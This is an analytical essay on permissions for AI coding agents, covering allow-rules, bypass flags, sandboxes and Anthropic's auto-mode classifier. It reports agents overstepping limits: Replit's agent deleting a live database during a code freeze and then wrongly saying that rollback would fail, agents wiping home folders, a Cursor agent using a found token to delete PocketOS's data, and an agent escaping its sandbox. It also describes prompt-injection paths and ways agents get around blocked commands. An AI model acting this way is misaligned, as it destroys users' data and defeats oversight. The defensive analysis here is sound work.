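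A rule that lets the agent run curl without approval prompts allows it to load documentation pages uninterrupted, but curl can also send files. If a web page later contains a hidden instruction to upload the project's password file, and the agent follows it, the same rule allows the upload without an approval prompt.

Users notice when a rule is too narrow because the agent keeps asking for approval, but they get no such reminder when a rule is too broad. They therefore have a regular reason to widen their rules and almost none to tighten them. UpGuard notes that once a developer allows an agent to run any Python command, that rule stays in the settings.

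Salerno and colleagues argue that tools shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because users may click "yes" out of tiredness or to meet a deadline. A broad rule that a developer accepts when tired remains in effect the next day.

UpGuard's study, published in January 2026, shows what such rules look like in practice. The company collected 18,470 of Claude Code's local settings files from public projects on GitHub and counted what they allowed the agent to do without asking:

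| Permission | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Search for files with any `find` command | 29.0% |
| Delete files with any `rm` command | 22.2% |
| Send or fetch data with any `curl` command | 21.3% |
| Upload code with any `git push` command | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program with Node | 14.4% |
| Run any command through the Bash shell | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files, about 200, contained a deny rule, which forbids a command outright.

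Some of these permissions are broader than they seem. The `find` command searches for files, but its `-exec` option can run any other command on the files it finds. UpGuard thinks many developers allowed such commands without realising this, which is plausible, though UpGuard didn't ask them.

UpGuard warns that an attacker could combine the permissions. Planted instructions could make an agent download a program with curl, run it with Python and push infected code to the developer's other projects, from which it could spread. The published shares don't show how many files allow all three steps, but it could be anything from none to 14.5%.

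### Who publishes a settings file

Developers normally keep this settings file out of shared code because it describes one person's setup. UpGuard's sample consists of files from people who shared theirs. They may be less careful than other developers, or hobbyists with little to lose. UpGuard also refers to "users", but it counted files, and one person with several projects may have published several files.

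The sample also leaves out developers who answer every prompt with a plain "yes", which never creates a rule, and those who always use a bypass flag and so don't need one. The 1.1% probably understates how many people forbid some commands, because Claude Code also reads rules that cover all of a user's projects or a whole company, and UpGuard didn't collect those files.

Anthropic's own records, which don't depend on who publishes a file, also show that broad rules are common. Besides the 49.5% with a hand-made rule for shell commands, Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which amounts to nearly the same thing. It is unclear from the wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with hand-made rules. In the first case, almost everyone with such a rule has allowed practically everything.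 In the second, about half of them have, or 24% of users. Either way, many developers who still see permission prompts have exempted the commands that can do the most harm.

In June 2026, the share of users with a hand-made rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of that growth occurred because rules don't expire, so anyone who makes one stays in the count unless they delete it.

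### Copied configuration files

If developers copy each other's settings, they can adopt someone else's permissions without deciding for themselves to grant them. UpGuard attributes broad permissions partly to copying, but a settings file doesn't record where its rules came from, and the company didn't look for matches between files.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, looked for matching agent configuration files across 10,008 public GitHub repositories. After adjusting for forks (copies of whole projects made through GitHub), Madatha found that 10.1% of the files were identical to a file in another repository. Of all matching pairs, including near matches, 75.5% were between different organisations. Madatha concludes that agent configurations circulate as shared components that nobody declares or tracks.

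The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the headline suggests. The 10.1% is a share of about 30,581 files, of which only 6,145 were agent files. The other 24,436 were GitHub Actions workflows, which build and test software automatically. The 3,075 copies could include none of the agent files or as many as half of them. The 75.5% isn't surprising, because the repositories belonged to 9,357 organisations and two chosen at random would almost always have different owners. Matches within one organisation were much more common than expected by chance.

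It is also unclear how many of the copied files set permissions. Many agent files only give instructions, such as how to format code. Madatha, who also presents a tool for managing such files, found permission limits in just 31 of the 6,145 agent files. The paper calls its search method fragile, and UpGuard had found thousands of permission files on the same site, so the search may have missed many.

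Madatha's figures suggest that people seldom revisit these files. About 58% had not changed since someone added them, although half were no more than four months old.

Skills are files that give an agent instructions for a particular task. Gao and colleagues, whose work Salerno and colleagues summarise, found that developers often copy skills and adapt the working steps, but leave the limits on the agent's behaviour largely unchanged. A copied skill may therefore carry over its first author's caution or carelessness.

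### Careful about code, less careful about actions

Usage records can't show whether people read a request before they approve it. Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents about this in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

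These habits tend to occur in the same people. If the seven habits were independent, and only 21% of respondents had each one, about 81% would have had at least one (1 − 0.79^7 ≈ 0.81). The actual figure was lower because some respondents approved many kinds of action this way while others approved none. Similarly, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing or planning, explained 2.1%.

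Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This may be because code stays on the screen as a list of changes, while for an approval request the developer has to predict what a command will do. However, respondents who inspected those lists of changes were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data, without close review.

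People who knew of an incident or a worrying practice involving agents were not more careful either. Of these 147 people, 103 (70%) often approved without close review, compared with 20 of the 46 (43%) who knew of none. Even after adjustment for people's use of agents and how they had joined the survey, the odds were 2.76 times as high among those who knew of an incident or worrying practice. Because so few people knew of none, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.8.

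Several explanations are still possible. Some respondents may have learned of an incident because they had approved something carelessly themselves. Others may tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, which would raise both answers, but the result held after the researchers removed 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven actions. Some of the worrying practices in the survey also don't concern approvals. For example, knowing about an agent writing passwords into code gives a developer more reason to check code than to read commands.

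Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. However, the risk of an agent's action depends on what the agent can access, and the survey doesn't show whether these developers' agents could access those systems.

Wu and colleagues recruited 124 of the respondents through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a paid survey service, and offered each person $6. The payment attracted false entries. Of 583 submissions, the researchers rejected 251 that passed the basic checks but took less than 13 minutes. One response they removed later began "A strong survey response would be:", apparently pasted from a chatbot. They chose the 13-minute limit after seeing the completion times, which could have affected the results. However,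 the limit removed nobody from the Prolific group, and the main findings in that group were in the same direction.

The survey had no question about allow-rules, so it can't show how many approval requests respondents had already stopped receiving. Approving a request without close review isn't always a mistake, particularly when the command is familiar or runs in a sandbox.

### Fatigue, deadlines, familiarity and sandboxes

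To look more closely at the reasons, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to write a survey that 115 others completed. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. People could choose more than one answer.

Respondents probably overstated how careful they were. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people said this without also saying that they read requests carefully. Some may have checked only the part they thought mattered, such as the command or the file name.

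The interviewees gave four main reasons for reading less closely: the number of requests, time pressure, familiarity with the requests, and working in a sandbox or another controlled environment. For some, there were too many requests to review. One interviewee with three hours left to deliver some work described generating the code without reading anything, testing it and shipping it.

The number of requests and the time pressure fit Herley's explanation, since reading the prompts takes effort that people would rather spend on their work. Kiro's users gave the same reason in complaints that Giri and Raina quote, including one that constant approvals kill "momentum". Familiarity is closer to Vaughan's explanation. One interviewee had worried about permissions "quite a bit", but the agent kept making similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring". The same person also said there were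 too many requests to read, and relied on a controlled environment. The burden of the prompts, fading concern and a real safeguard all gave this developer reason to pay less attention to the prompts, and an interview can't show which mattered most.

Even with familiarity, people were more careful about some requests than others. Of the survey's respondents, 76.6% said they checked a request more carefully when it involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when it was unexpected. A smaller group, 22.4%, refused blanket permissions and preferred the agent to ask each time. This selective attention can be sensible because it saves effort for the requests that matter, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine, as with the Python script that runs whatever code it contains.

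Stories of accidents had made at least one interviewee more cautious. This is compatible with the results on known incidents, which might suggest the opposite, because Wu's team compared different people at one point in time, while this interviewee described a change in their own behaviour.

The researchers recruited respondents through their contacts, social media and Reddit groups, so people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to answer. More than half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. Like Wu's team, the researchers relied on self-reports.

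Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched them write code with Gemini CLI. None of them included a security requirement in their first instruction to the agent, even those who had just explained the relevant danger. The task tested how people give instructions, not how they answer permission prompts, but it suggests that the security awareness people show in an interview is a poor guide to what they do when coding.

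### Whether anyone measured peer influence

None of these studies measured whether developers remove permission prompts because others do. The vendors counted what users did, and the two surveys covered reasons and habits, but neither reports a question about what respondents believed their colleagues did or whether a colleague or blog post had influenced their settings.

The closest result comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that respondents who felt more pressure to keep up with others were slightly more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand (a correlation of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match). This result is about approving code, not commands, and the pressure may have been to work faster rather than to copy how colleagues work. One respondent wrote that developers at their workplace were "very pressured" to use AI, which sounds more like an instruction from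 management than social proof.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its maker because of experience or reputation. The question combined respondents' own experience with reputation, which comes from other people, so the figure doesn't isolate other people's influence.

Some developers may start bypassing approval prompts without copying anyone. Bappy and colleagues report that engineers had independently begun to restrict what their agents could do, without formal guidance from their employers. If people can work out a protective habit alone, they can presumably also discover alone that a bypass flag stops the prompts. "Independently" may overstate it, though, because people don't always remember where they picked up an idea.

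The large differences between developers in Wu's survey could come from personal temperament or from different team norms. The researchers didn't compare people who worked together, so the survey can't separate the two explanations. A vendor could test whether teammates influence each other by checking its existing records to see whether developers become more likely to use a bypass flag after a teammate starts using one. It would still have to separate imitation from the effects of a shared deadline or a new company policy. A survey could measure the descriptive norm directly by asking users how many of their colleagues they think run agents without approval prompts, and comparing the answers with the users' own settings.

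## Accidents, and the rule of running agents only in a container

Developers hear about accidents through the same blogs and forums that recommend switching off permission prompts, so a frightening story might change their minds. But several of the best-known accidents of 2025 and 2026 were not caused by a bypass flag. The companies involved changed their products afterwards. It is much less clear whether developers changed their habits.

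### A live database at Replit

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). This happened during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any changes to the live system.

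Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising a planning-only mode that could not endanger a live project, which suggests that the freeze was an instruction the agent could disregard. Lemkin does not seem to have switched off any control. The agent could delete the live data because nothing separated that data from its development work.

Lemkin asked about restoring the data, and the agent wrongly answered that Replit's rollback feature would not work. He recovered the data himself. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* noted that Replit's introductory guide described rollback as covering database changes. In that headline, The Stack blames Lemkin, and readers who attribute an accident to one user's foolishness have little reason to change their own habits.

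Replit began giving each app two databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default. *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, published by Lemkin's own company, SaaStr, concluded that this separation would have prevented the deletion. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that existing apps would get the separation automatically. Replit's *Development and production* still describes this arrangement. The arrangement protects even careless users, which a warning could not do.

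### Home folders deleted with and without the flag

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes three cases in which Claude Code deleted, or tried to delete, far more than its user wanted. Docker makes a sandbox for agents, so it has an interest in telling such stories, but it gives enough detail to compare the cases.

In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run a deletion command starting from the top of the file system. Linux blocked the deletion of system files, but the command deleted every file Wolak's account owned. Wolak was not using the bypass flag. According to Docker, the permission system failed to detect how much the command would delete.

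In a November case, the agent mistakenly created a folder named `~`. It later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, but the command line treats an unquoted `~` as the user's home folder. A person who knew about the stray folder could have read that command carefully and still approved it.

The third was the December case in which Claude Code wiped most of a Mac. The user had asked it to clean up an old project, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The final `~/` refers to the user's home directory, so the command also deleted their documents, saved passwords and application data, and nothing could be recovered from the disk. Docker discusses the bypass flag at length but does not say that this user had turned it on.

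Anthropic labelled Wolak's report a security bug. Claude Code now asks before deleting certain critical directories even with the flag on, but it is unclear whether these accidents prompted the change. Its optional sandbox was not a response to Wolak's report. Wolak filed the report on 21 October, and in a talk that day Willison described the sandbox as a day old.

tamnd posted the Mac case to Hacker News as *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*. Some commenters recommended containers or separate accounts. One did not believe the story, finding it odd that someone able to read the agent's logs had no backup. Another called AI tools "honestly unusable without running in yolo mode", because they found it infuriating to approve a command every 3 to 15 seconds.

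Some months before this accident became news, a commenter called mjd had stopped running Claude Code outside a container. He did so because he had seen it work on a file outside the folder it was supposed to stay in, even without the bypass flag.

### An access token at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found an access token for Railway, the company hosting the database, on the user's computer. It sent Railway a request to delete a storage volume that held both the database and its backups. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that some customers could not run their businesses without the software.

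In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token allowed access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway also offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that its sign-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older interface the agent used deleted data immediately.

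The request was a `curl` command containing the word `volumeDelete`, so an attentive person could have stopped it at a permission prompt. But a developer with a rule allowing any `curl` command would not have seen a prompt, and about a fifth of the settings files UpGuard collected had such a rule.

Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent had used. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked what would change. One person who replied had added an extra backup. Another put some of the blame on the victim, as had happened with Replit, and thought customers would "be fine" unless they left a production key "in a random file like this guy did".

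Leaving prompts on does not protect developers from every misuse of an agent. In August 2025, attackers who had compromised Nx, a popular build tool, stole thousands of developers' credentials and ran AI agents on victims' machines with flags that bypass permission prompts (Okta, *The s1ngularity attack*; CyberInsider). The victims' own prompt settings made no difference because the attackers chose the launch options. GitHub disabled the repositories that had received the stolen data.

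### Whether the accidents changed the habit

In August 2026, after all these accidents, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with a bypass flag. The accidents had not made the practice rare, but without a comparable earlier figure nobody can tell whether they reduced it.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a survey from May, the month after the PocketOS deletion, in which 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. This suggests more caution, but someone who switches off the prompts and watches the screen could also truthfully give that answer.

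One commenter wrote of the wiped Mac that "the funny thing about it is how no one learns". Another replied that individuals probably do learn, but new beginners arrive every day. Stack Overflow's figures support the reply. If its two surveys are comparable, the rise in agent use from 31% to 59% of developers means that at least 47% of agent users in 2026 were new (28 ÷ 59). The overall rate of bypassing prompts could therefore stay the same even if everyone who heard about an accident became more careful, though Wu and colleagues' survey gives little sign that they did.

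Willison had predicted that coding agents would suffer a security disaster comparable to Challenger in 2026. In August he still hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year, so he evidently did not count PocketOS as that disaster. Most accidents so far had each hurt only one person or company, and in the Replit and PocketOS cases the data was recovered. A developer weighing the average loss, as Herley thinks people do, may have had little reason to give up the convenience of switching off the controls.

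### "Safe YOLO mode"

Many developers and vendors settled on a compromise of letting people switch off the prompts, but only inside a sandbox. Anthropic's documentation included an early version called "Safe YOLO mode". Anthropic told users to run Claude Code with the bypass flag "in a container without internet access" (quoted by Willison in September 2025) and linked to a ready-made container setup.

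Following "without internet access" literally would stop Claude Code from working, because its AI model runs on remote servers. Willison interpreted the phrase as limiting connections to a list of trusted hosts. In his October talk, he said that controlling files is easy but controlling the network is "really hard".

The sandbox that Anthropic added to Claude Code that month does both. On a Mac, it uses Apple's `sandbox-exec` tool, which restricts the files a command may touch. Network requests pass through a program that allows only addresses on a list. Willison pointed out that `sandbox-exec`, which Codex also used, had been deprecated since at least 2017, meaning that Apple discourages its use and may remove it.

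Amazon set different conditions for its agent, Kiro. In the documentation, it tells people who trust all tools to back up important data, use cloud credentials with minimal permissions and carefully monitor everything the agent does. But people usually switch off prompts so they can do something else while the agent works, which is hard to reconcile with monitoring it carefully.

Docker used the compromise in its marketing. *Docker Sandboxes: Run Agents in YOLO Mode, Safely* (Jia, Sekaran and Karia, 2026) argues that people gain most from agents by letting them run autonomously. In September, Jia and Sekaran wrote that the danger "isn't the autonomy, it's where the autonomy runs". Docker thus helped make YOLO mode respectable, as long as people used it in a sandbox.

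Docker's sandbox is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The agent can access the project folder but not the rest of the developer's home folder, and Docker by default blocks sharing of folders that usually hold credentials, such as `~/.ssh`.

### What a sandbox stops

Suppose an agent is working without prompts on a project whose folder contains a password. The developer's home folder holds other keys. The table shows what could happen in four arrangements if the agent made the December mistake or followed an attacker's instructions:

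| Where the agent runs | `rm -rf ~/` deletes | Password in the project | Keys in the developer's home folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own account | The developer's home folder | Can leak | Can leak |
| Separate account | The agent's home folder | Can leak | Out of reach if file permissions are right |
| Container with open network | The container's home folder | Can leak | Out of reach unless shared |
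| Container limited to trusted hosts | The container's home folder | Harder to leak | Out of reach unless shared |

A list of trusted hosts leaves a gap if one of them is a site where anyone can upload files, such as GitHub.

The project itself is also at risk. If the container shares the real project folder and allows changes, a deletion inside the container also deletes the originals. Docker says the worst an agent can do is destroy a workspace that the developer can restore from the source repository, but the developer can restore only work already saved there. Codex's sandbox partly addresses the risk of deletion. Barbaste and colleagues found that it makes the `.git` folder, where Git keeps a project's saved history, read-only even when the agent can edit everything around it.

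*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives a rough idea of how many accidents a file barrier could have contained. Of its 290 reports, 207 describe actual harm or a demonstrated attack. The harm extended beyond the project, where a sandbox would help most, in 42% of those where the researchers could tell how far it reached. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the cases. The loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where it was clear whether the victim could recover. These percentages probably overstate the severity of ordinary accidents, because people seldom report a mistake they fixed quickly.

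A sandbox might not have saved PocketOS's database. A container would have hidden the token from the agent if the token was stored outside the project. But an agent whose job includes managing Railway needs a token and a connection to Railway even inside a container, so the damage it can do depends on what the token permits. Willison had described a good way to handle this in September 2025. He wanted Claude Code to work on a hosting service, so he created a separate organisation there with a $5 budget and gave the agent a key that worked only for that organisation.

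A capable agent may also escape its container. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites a case in which an OpenAI agent exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get out of its sandbox, reached the internet and inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

More often, in 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work, sometimes because it blocked tests or builds and sometimes because it left valuable files exposed. When a command is blocked, some agents ask to run it outside the sandbox. Repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off, as OpenAI found with Codex.

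### Separate accounts, hooks and ways to undo

Some developers, including Jungwirth, give the agent a separate user account. He avoids virtual machines partly because he doubts that they confine an agent well. With Vagrant, a tool for setting up virtual machines, the virtual machine can by default edit a shared folder containing its own configuration file, so an agent could leave "a surprise" there for the next time he ran a command. With a separate account, though, he has not found a comfortable way to let Claude run containers without giving it more power over his computer.

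The newsletter post *Dangerously Skip Permissions* calls a separate account "far less than perfect isolation", but enough to stop "a bumbling intern" from destroying anything important. Its author also gave the agent its own browser, with none of his data or logins. He then wrote a script that adds the bypass flag whenever he types `claude`. The account remains a barrier as long as he always starts the agent from it.

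The Hacker News commenters disagreed about whether a separate account is enough. One, who helped run Linux machines with hundreds of users, said it was safe because nobody should let every account change important files. mjd replied that what mattered was whether he had ever done so by accident, and that he didn't know. mjd used both a container and a separate account.

Another commenter had set up a hook, a script that runs before each of the agent's actions, to block every `rm -rf` command. A reply asked whether it would also block a deletion written in Python or C. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that filters in general have this weakness, because many different commands can delete the same file. A hook like this could have stopped the December command, which used `rm -rf`, but it would not reliably stop an agent that tries another method after the first fails.

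Some protections let people undo the damage. One commenter suggested saving a snapshot of the whole file system before each command that changes something. YoloFS, from the same study as the 290 reports, is a version of this idea that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less. YoloFS also has to control which files an agent can read, since nobody can undo a leak.

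### How many bypass sessions run in a sandbox

There seems to be no published figure for this, and Anthropic does not break down its 25% of sessions by whether they ran in a sandbox.

The closest measure of how many developers follow this rule is a survey by Prasakis, who found that fewer than 40% of 68 people using coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited them through his professional contacts, a Zurich startup community and online groups at Georgia Tech, and treats the result as anecdotal. He was also developing his own sandbox.

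Even if the 40% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many of the people who bypass prompts use a sandbox. If 25% of users bypassed prompts and 40% used a sandbox, all of those who bypassed prompts could be using a sandbox, or none of them. They may be more likely than other users to use one, because they need it more, or less likely, because they dislike anything that slows them down.

Prasakis's respondents had trouble sharing files with the sandbox and setting up their tools and logins again inside it. Such problems may deter even people who know the advice. *Sysamin Claude*, on tmy.se, considers an online sandbox, a container, a separate account and Claude Code's built-in sandbox. Its writer had just spent ten minutes finding out why a project failed in the online sandbox, and he disliked maintaining a container. A separate account would have complicated his use of GitHub, and he doubted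 that the built-in sandbox made much difference. He ran Claude on his laptop in YOLO mode without any of them, and wrote, "For now, I take the risk".

He kept his code on a remote server and made frequent backups. He refused to give Claude unlimited rights on a remote server, where he expected it to be fine "for a while, until it would not", but he did not apply that reasoning to his laptop.

### Whether the condition drops out

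The full rule is to put a barrier around the files, restrict the network and keep valuable secrets out of the container. Short versions tend to keep only the first part. On his closing slide, Willison wrote only "in a sandbox". *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* quotes a note about containers that Anthropic's engineers put beside their C compiler command. The note does not mention the network, and because it is separate from the command, anyone who copies only the command leaves it out.

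The condition sometimes became stricter as people repeated it. When Willison passed on Ronacher's tip in June 2025, he mentioned a container, which Ronacher treated as optional. In September 2026, Jia and Sekaran asked for limited access and "no real secrets" as well as isolation, which was stricter than many earlier versions.

The posts also don't clearly show anyone copying a tip and losing the container condition by accident. Steinberger and Ronacher both knew about containers and decided to work without one, and *Sysamin Claude* describes the same choice. Sewell did not mention containers, but he also did not say where he had learned about the flag. These cases suggest that people drop the condition mainly because it takes effort to follow. Readers who paste a command without seeing the condition would mostly be missing from this evidence, because they seldom write posts about it.

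Anthropic could make the condition harder to drop by building it into the flag. Claude Code already checks for a sandbox when someone uses the flag from the root account, and it could do so for every account. People who now use the flag on their laptops without a sandbox would have to set one up, give up the flag or switch to an agent with neither permission prompts nor a sandbox, such as Pi.

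## Automated review as the new default

Anthropic has offered people who are tired of permission prompts an alternative to the bypass flag, rather than requiring a sandbox to use the flag. The alternative is auto mode, its form of automated review, which was introduced as an option in March 2026 and was Claude Code's default starting mode by early October.

### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files, search them and edit code inside the project folder without review, because reading changes nothing and the developer can check and undo edits with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring on the side of blocking. If it decides to block the action, it reviews the action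 again and reasons before making a final decision.

The classifier has to judge whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. For example, if a developer asks only for a bug fix and the agent meets a login error, the classifier should block the agent from searching configuration files for another access key. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or web pages and file contents, where an attacker may have planted instructions. A separate scan checks for planted instructions. The drawback is that when the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

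After a block, the session continues, and Claude receives the reason along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The wording of the refusal matters because another command can often do the same thing as the blocked one. In version 2.1.281, Anthropic told Claude that a refusal covered the outcome as well as the exact command, but the changelog (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the company withdrew this change on 7 October without giving a reason.

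Auto mode still applies the user's permission rules before the classifier, with one exception. It sets aside allow-rules broad enough to run any code, such as `Bash(python:*)`, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. This removes much of the risk created by years of clicking "don't ask again", though Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Its published examples cover shells, interpreters and package managers but not `Bash(curl:*)`, which about a fifth of UpGuard's settings files contained. If that rule stays in force, an upload with curl could still go through unreviewed.

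Auto mode has stopped serious mistakes at Anthropic. In one case, Anthropic reports, a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes in about two thousand pods (groups of one or more containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips.

### From preview to default

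Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview, at first only for the Team plan. Anthropic added the Pro plan in May, and in early June Anthropic (2026) let customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft opt in. By mid-July Anthropic had also renamed the "default" mode, which asks for approval, to "Manual" (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*).

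Auto mode became the default on 14 August for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic had announced the change a week earlier, when it also stopped charging those customers for the extra processing. Enterprise and cloud customers got the change later so that their administrators could review it first. Version 2.1.283 made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) also records. Anthropic released that version between 2 September, when Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (2026) described 2.1.258 as the version to install, and 6 October.

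On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It gave no date for Enterprise organisations but said it would email their administrators before the change. An Enterprise developer who opens a current version of Claude Code in a terminal normally starts in auto mode, unless the company has chosen another mode or turned auto mode off. Some sessions still begin in Manual when a script starts them without choosing a mode, for instance on third-party cloud services.

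Anthropic's advice on auto mode became looser. In March the company recommended using it in isolated environments, much as it did for the bypass flag. The August announcement dropped that recommendation and asked users only to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic had tested and strengthened the classifier in the months between, which may justify the change. But the announcement left out isolation, as several bloggers had in their advice on the bypass flag.

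### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's main evidence for the new default was its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one planted dangerous command. A research vendor ran the sessions in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not why, and nothing dangerous ran, whatever they chose. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

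| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, while auto mode blocked 800 that the testers allowed. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past auto mode seem to have been harder for people too. Anthropic published the total blocked by each and the counts of 800 and six, and the remaining figures are calculated from those.

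Auto mode blocked dangerous commands at a steady rate through long sessions, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5%. Habituation can explain that decline, but not why testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared because the project wasn't theirs and they knew they were in a test environment. Developers might check more carefully when their own files are at risk.

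The test may also have favored the classifier, which compares commands with the user's request. A command swapped in from outside probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for. Anthropic gave no examples of these commands. It also did not say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

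Still, these faults would have to be very large to reverse the result. Auto mode let through 116 commands and the testers let through 910, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions for the same number to get through. That margin matters because Anthropic also promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents working for hours.

### Errors on real work

Anthropic's March tests were harder. The company collected 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and the full classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach nobody noticed.

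In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

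Anthropic could have missed fewer overreaching actions by blocking more actions overall. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, or 850 in every 10,000. Adding the second stage cut that to about 40 but let more overreaching actions through. SELinux's first policy in Fedora shows what can happen when a control blocks too much routine work.

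At the payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic offered as evidence that auto mode was "doing real work". But at the March false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce a block in 10% of sessions if each session contained about 26 harmless actions (1 − 0.996^26 ≈ 0.10). The blocks could therefore be useful, mistaken or any mixture of the two.

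To compare the modes in ordinary use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed such use of their data. An AI model rated how much harm each session had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Unrequested harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

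But users chose their own mode, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic advised people to review risky production work by hand, which would put more dangerous tasks in the manual group. Half of active users had also written their own rule for shell commands, so the harmful command may have run without a prompt in some "manual" sessions.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 10,000 sessions and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, the reverse of the published order. Anthropic didn't publish the numbers needed to rule this out.

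Outside researchers found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an April 2026 study by Ji, Li and colleagues, which used 128 requests written to make the user's permission unclear. Auto mode let through 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions. The two miss rates don't contradict each other, because Anthropic had found its classifier weakest when the user's permission was unclear.

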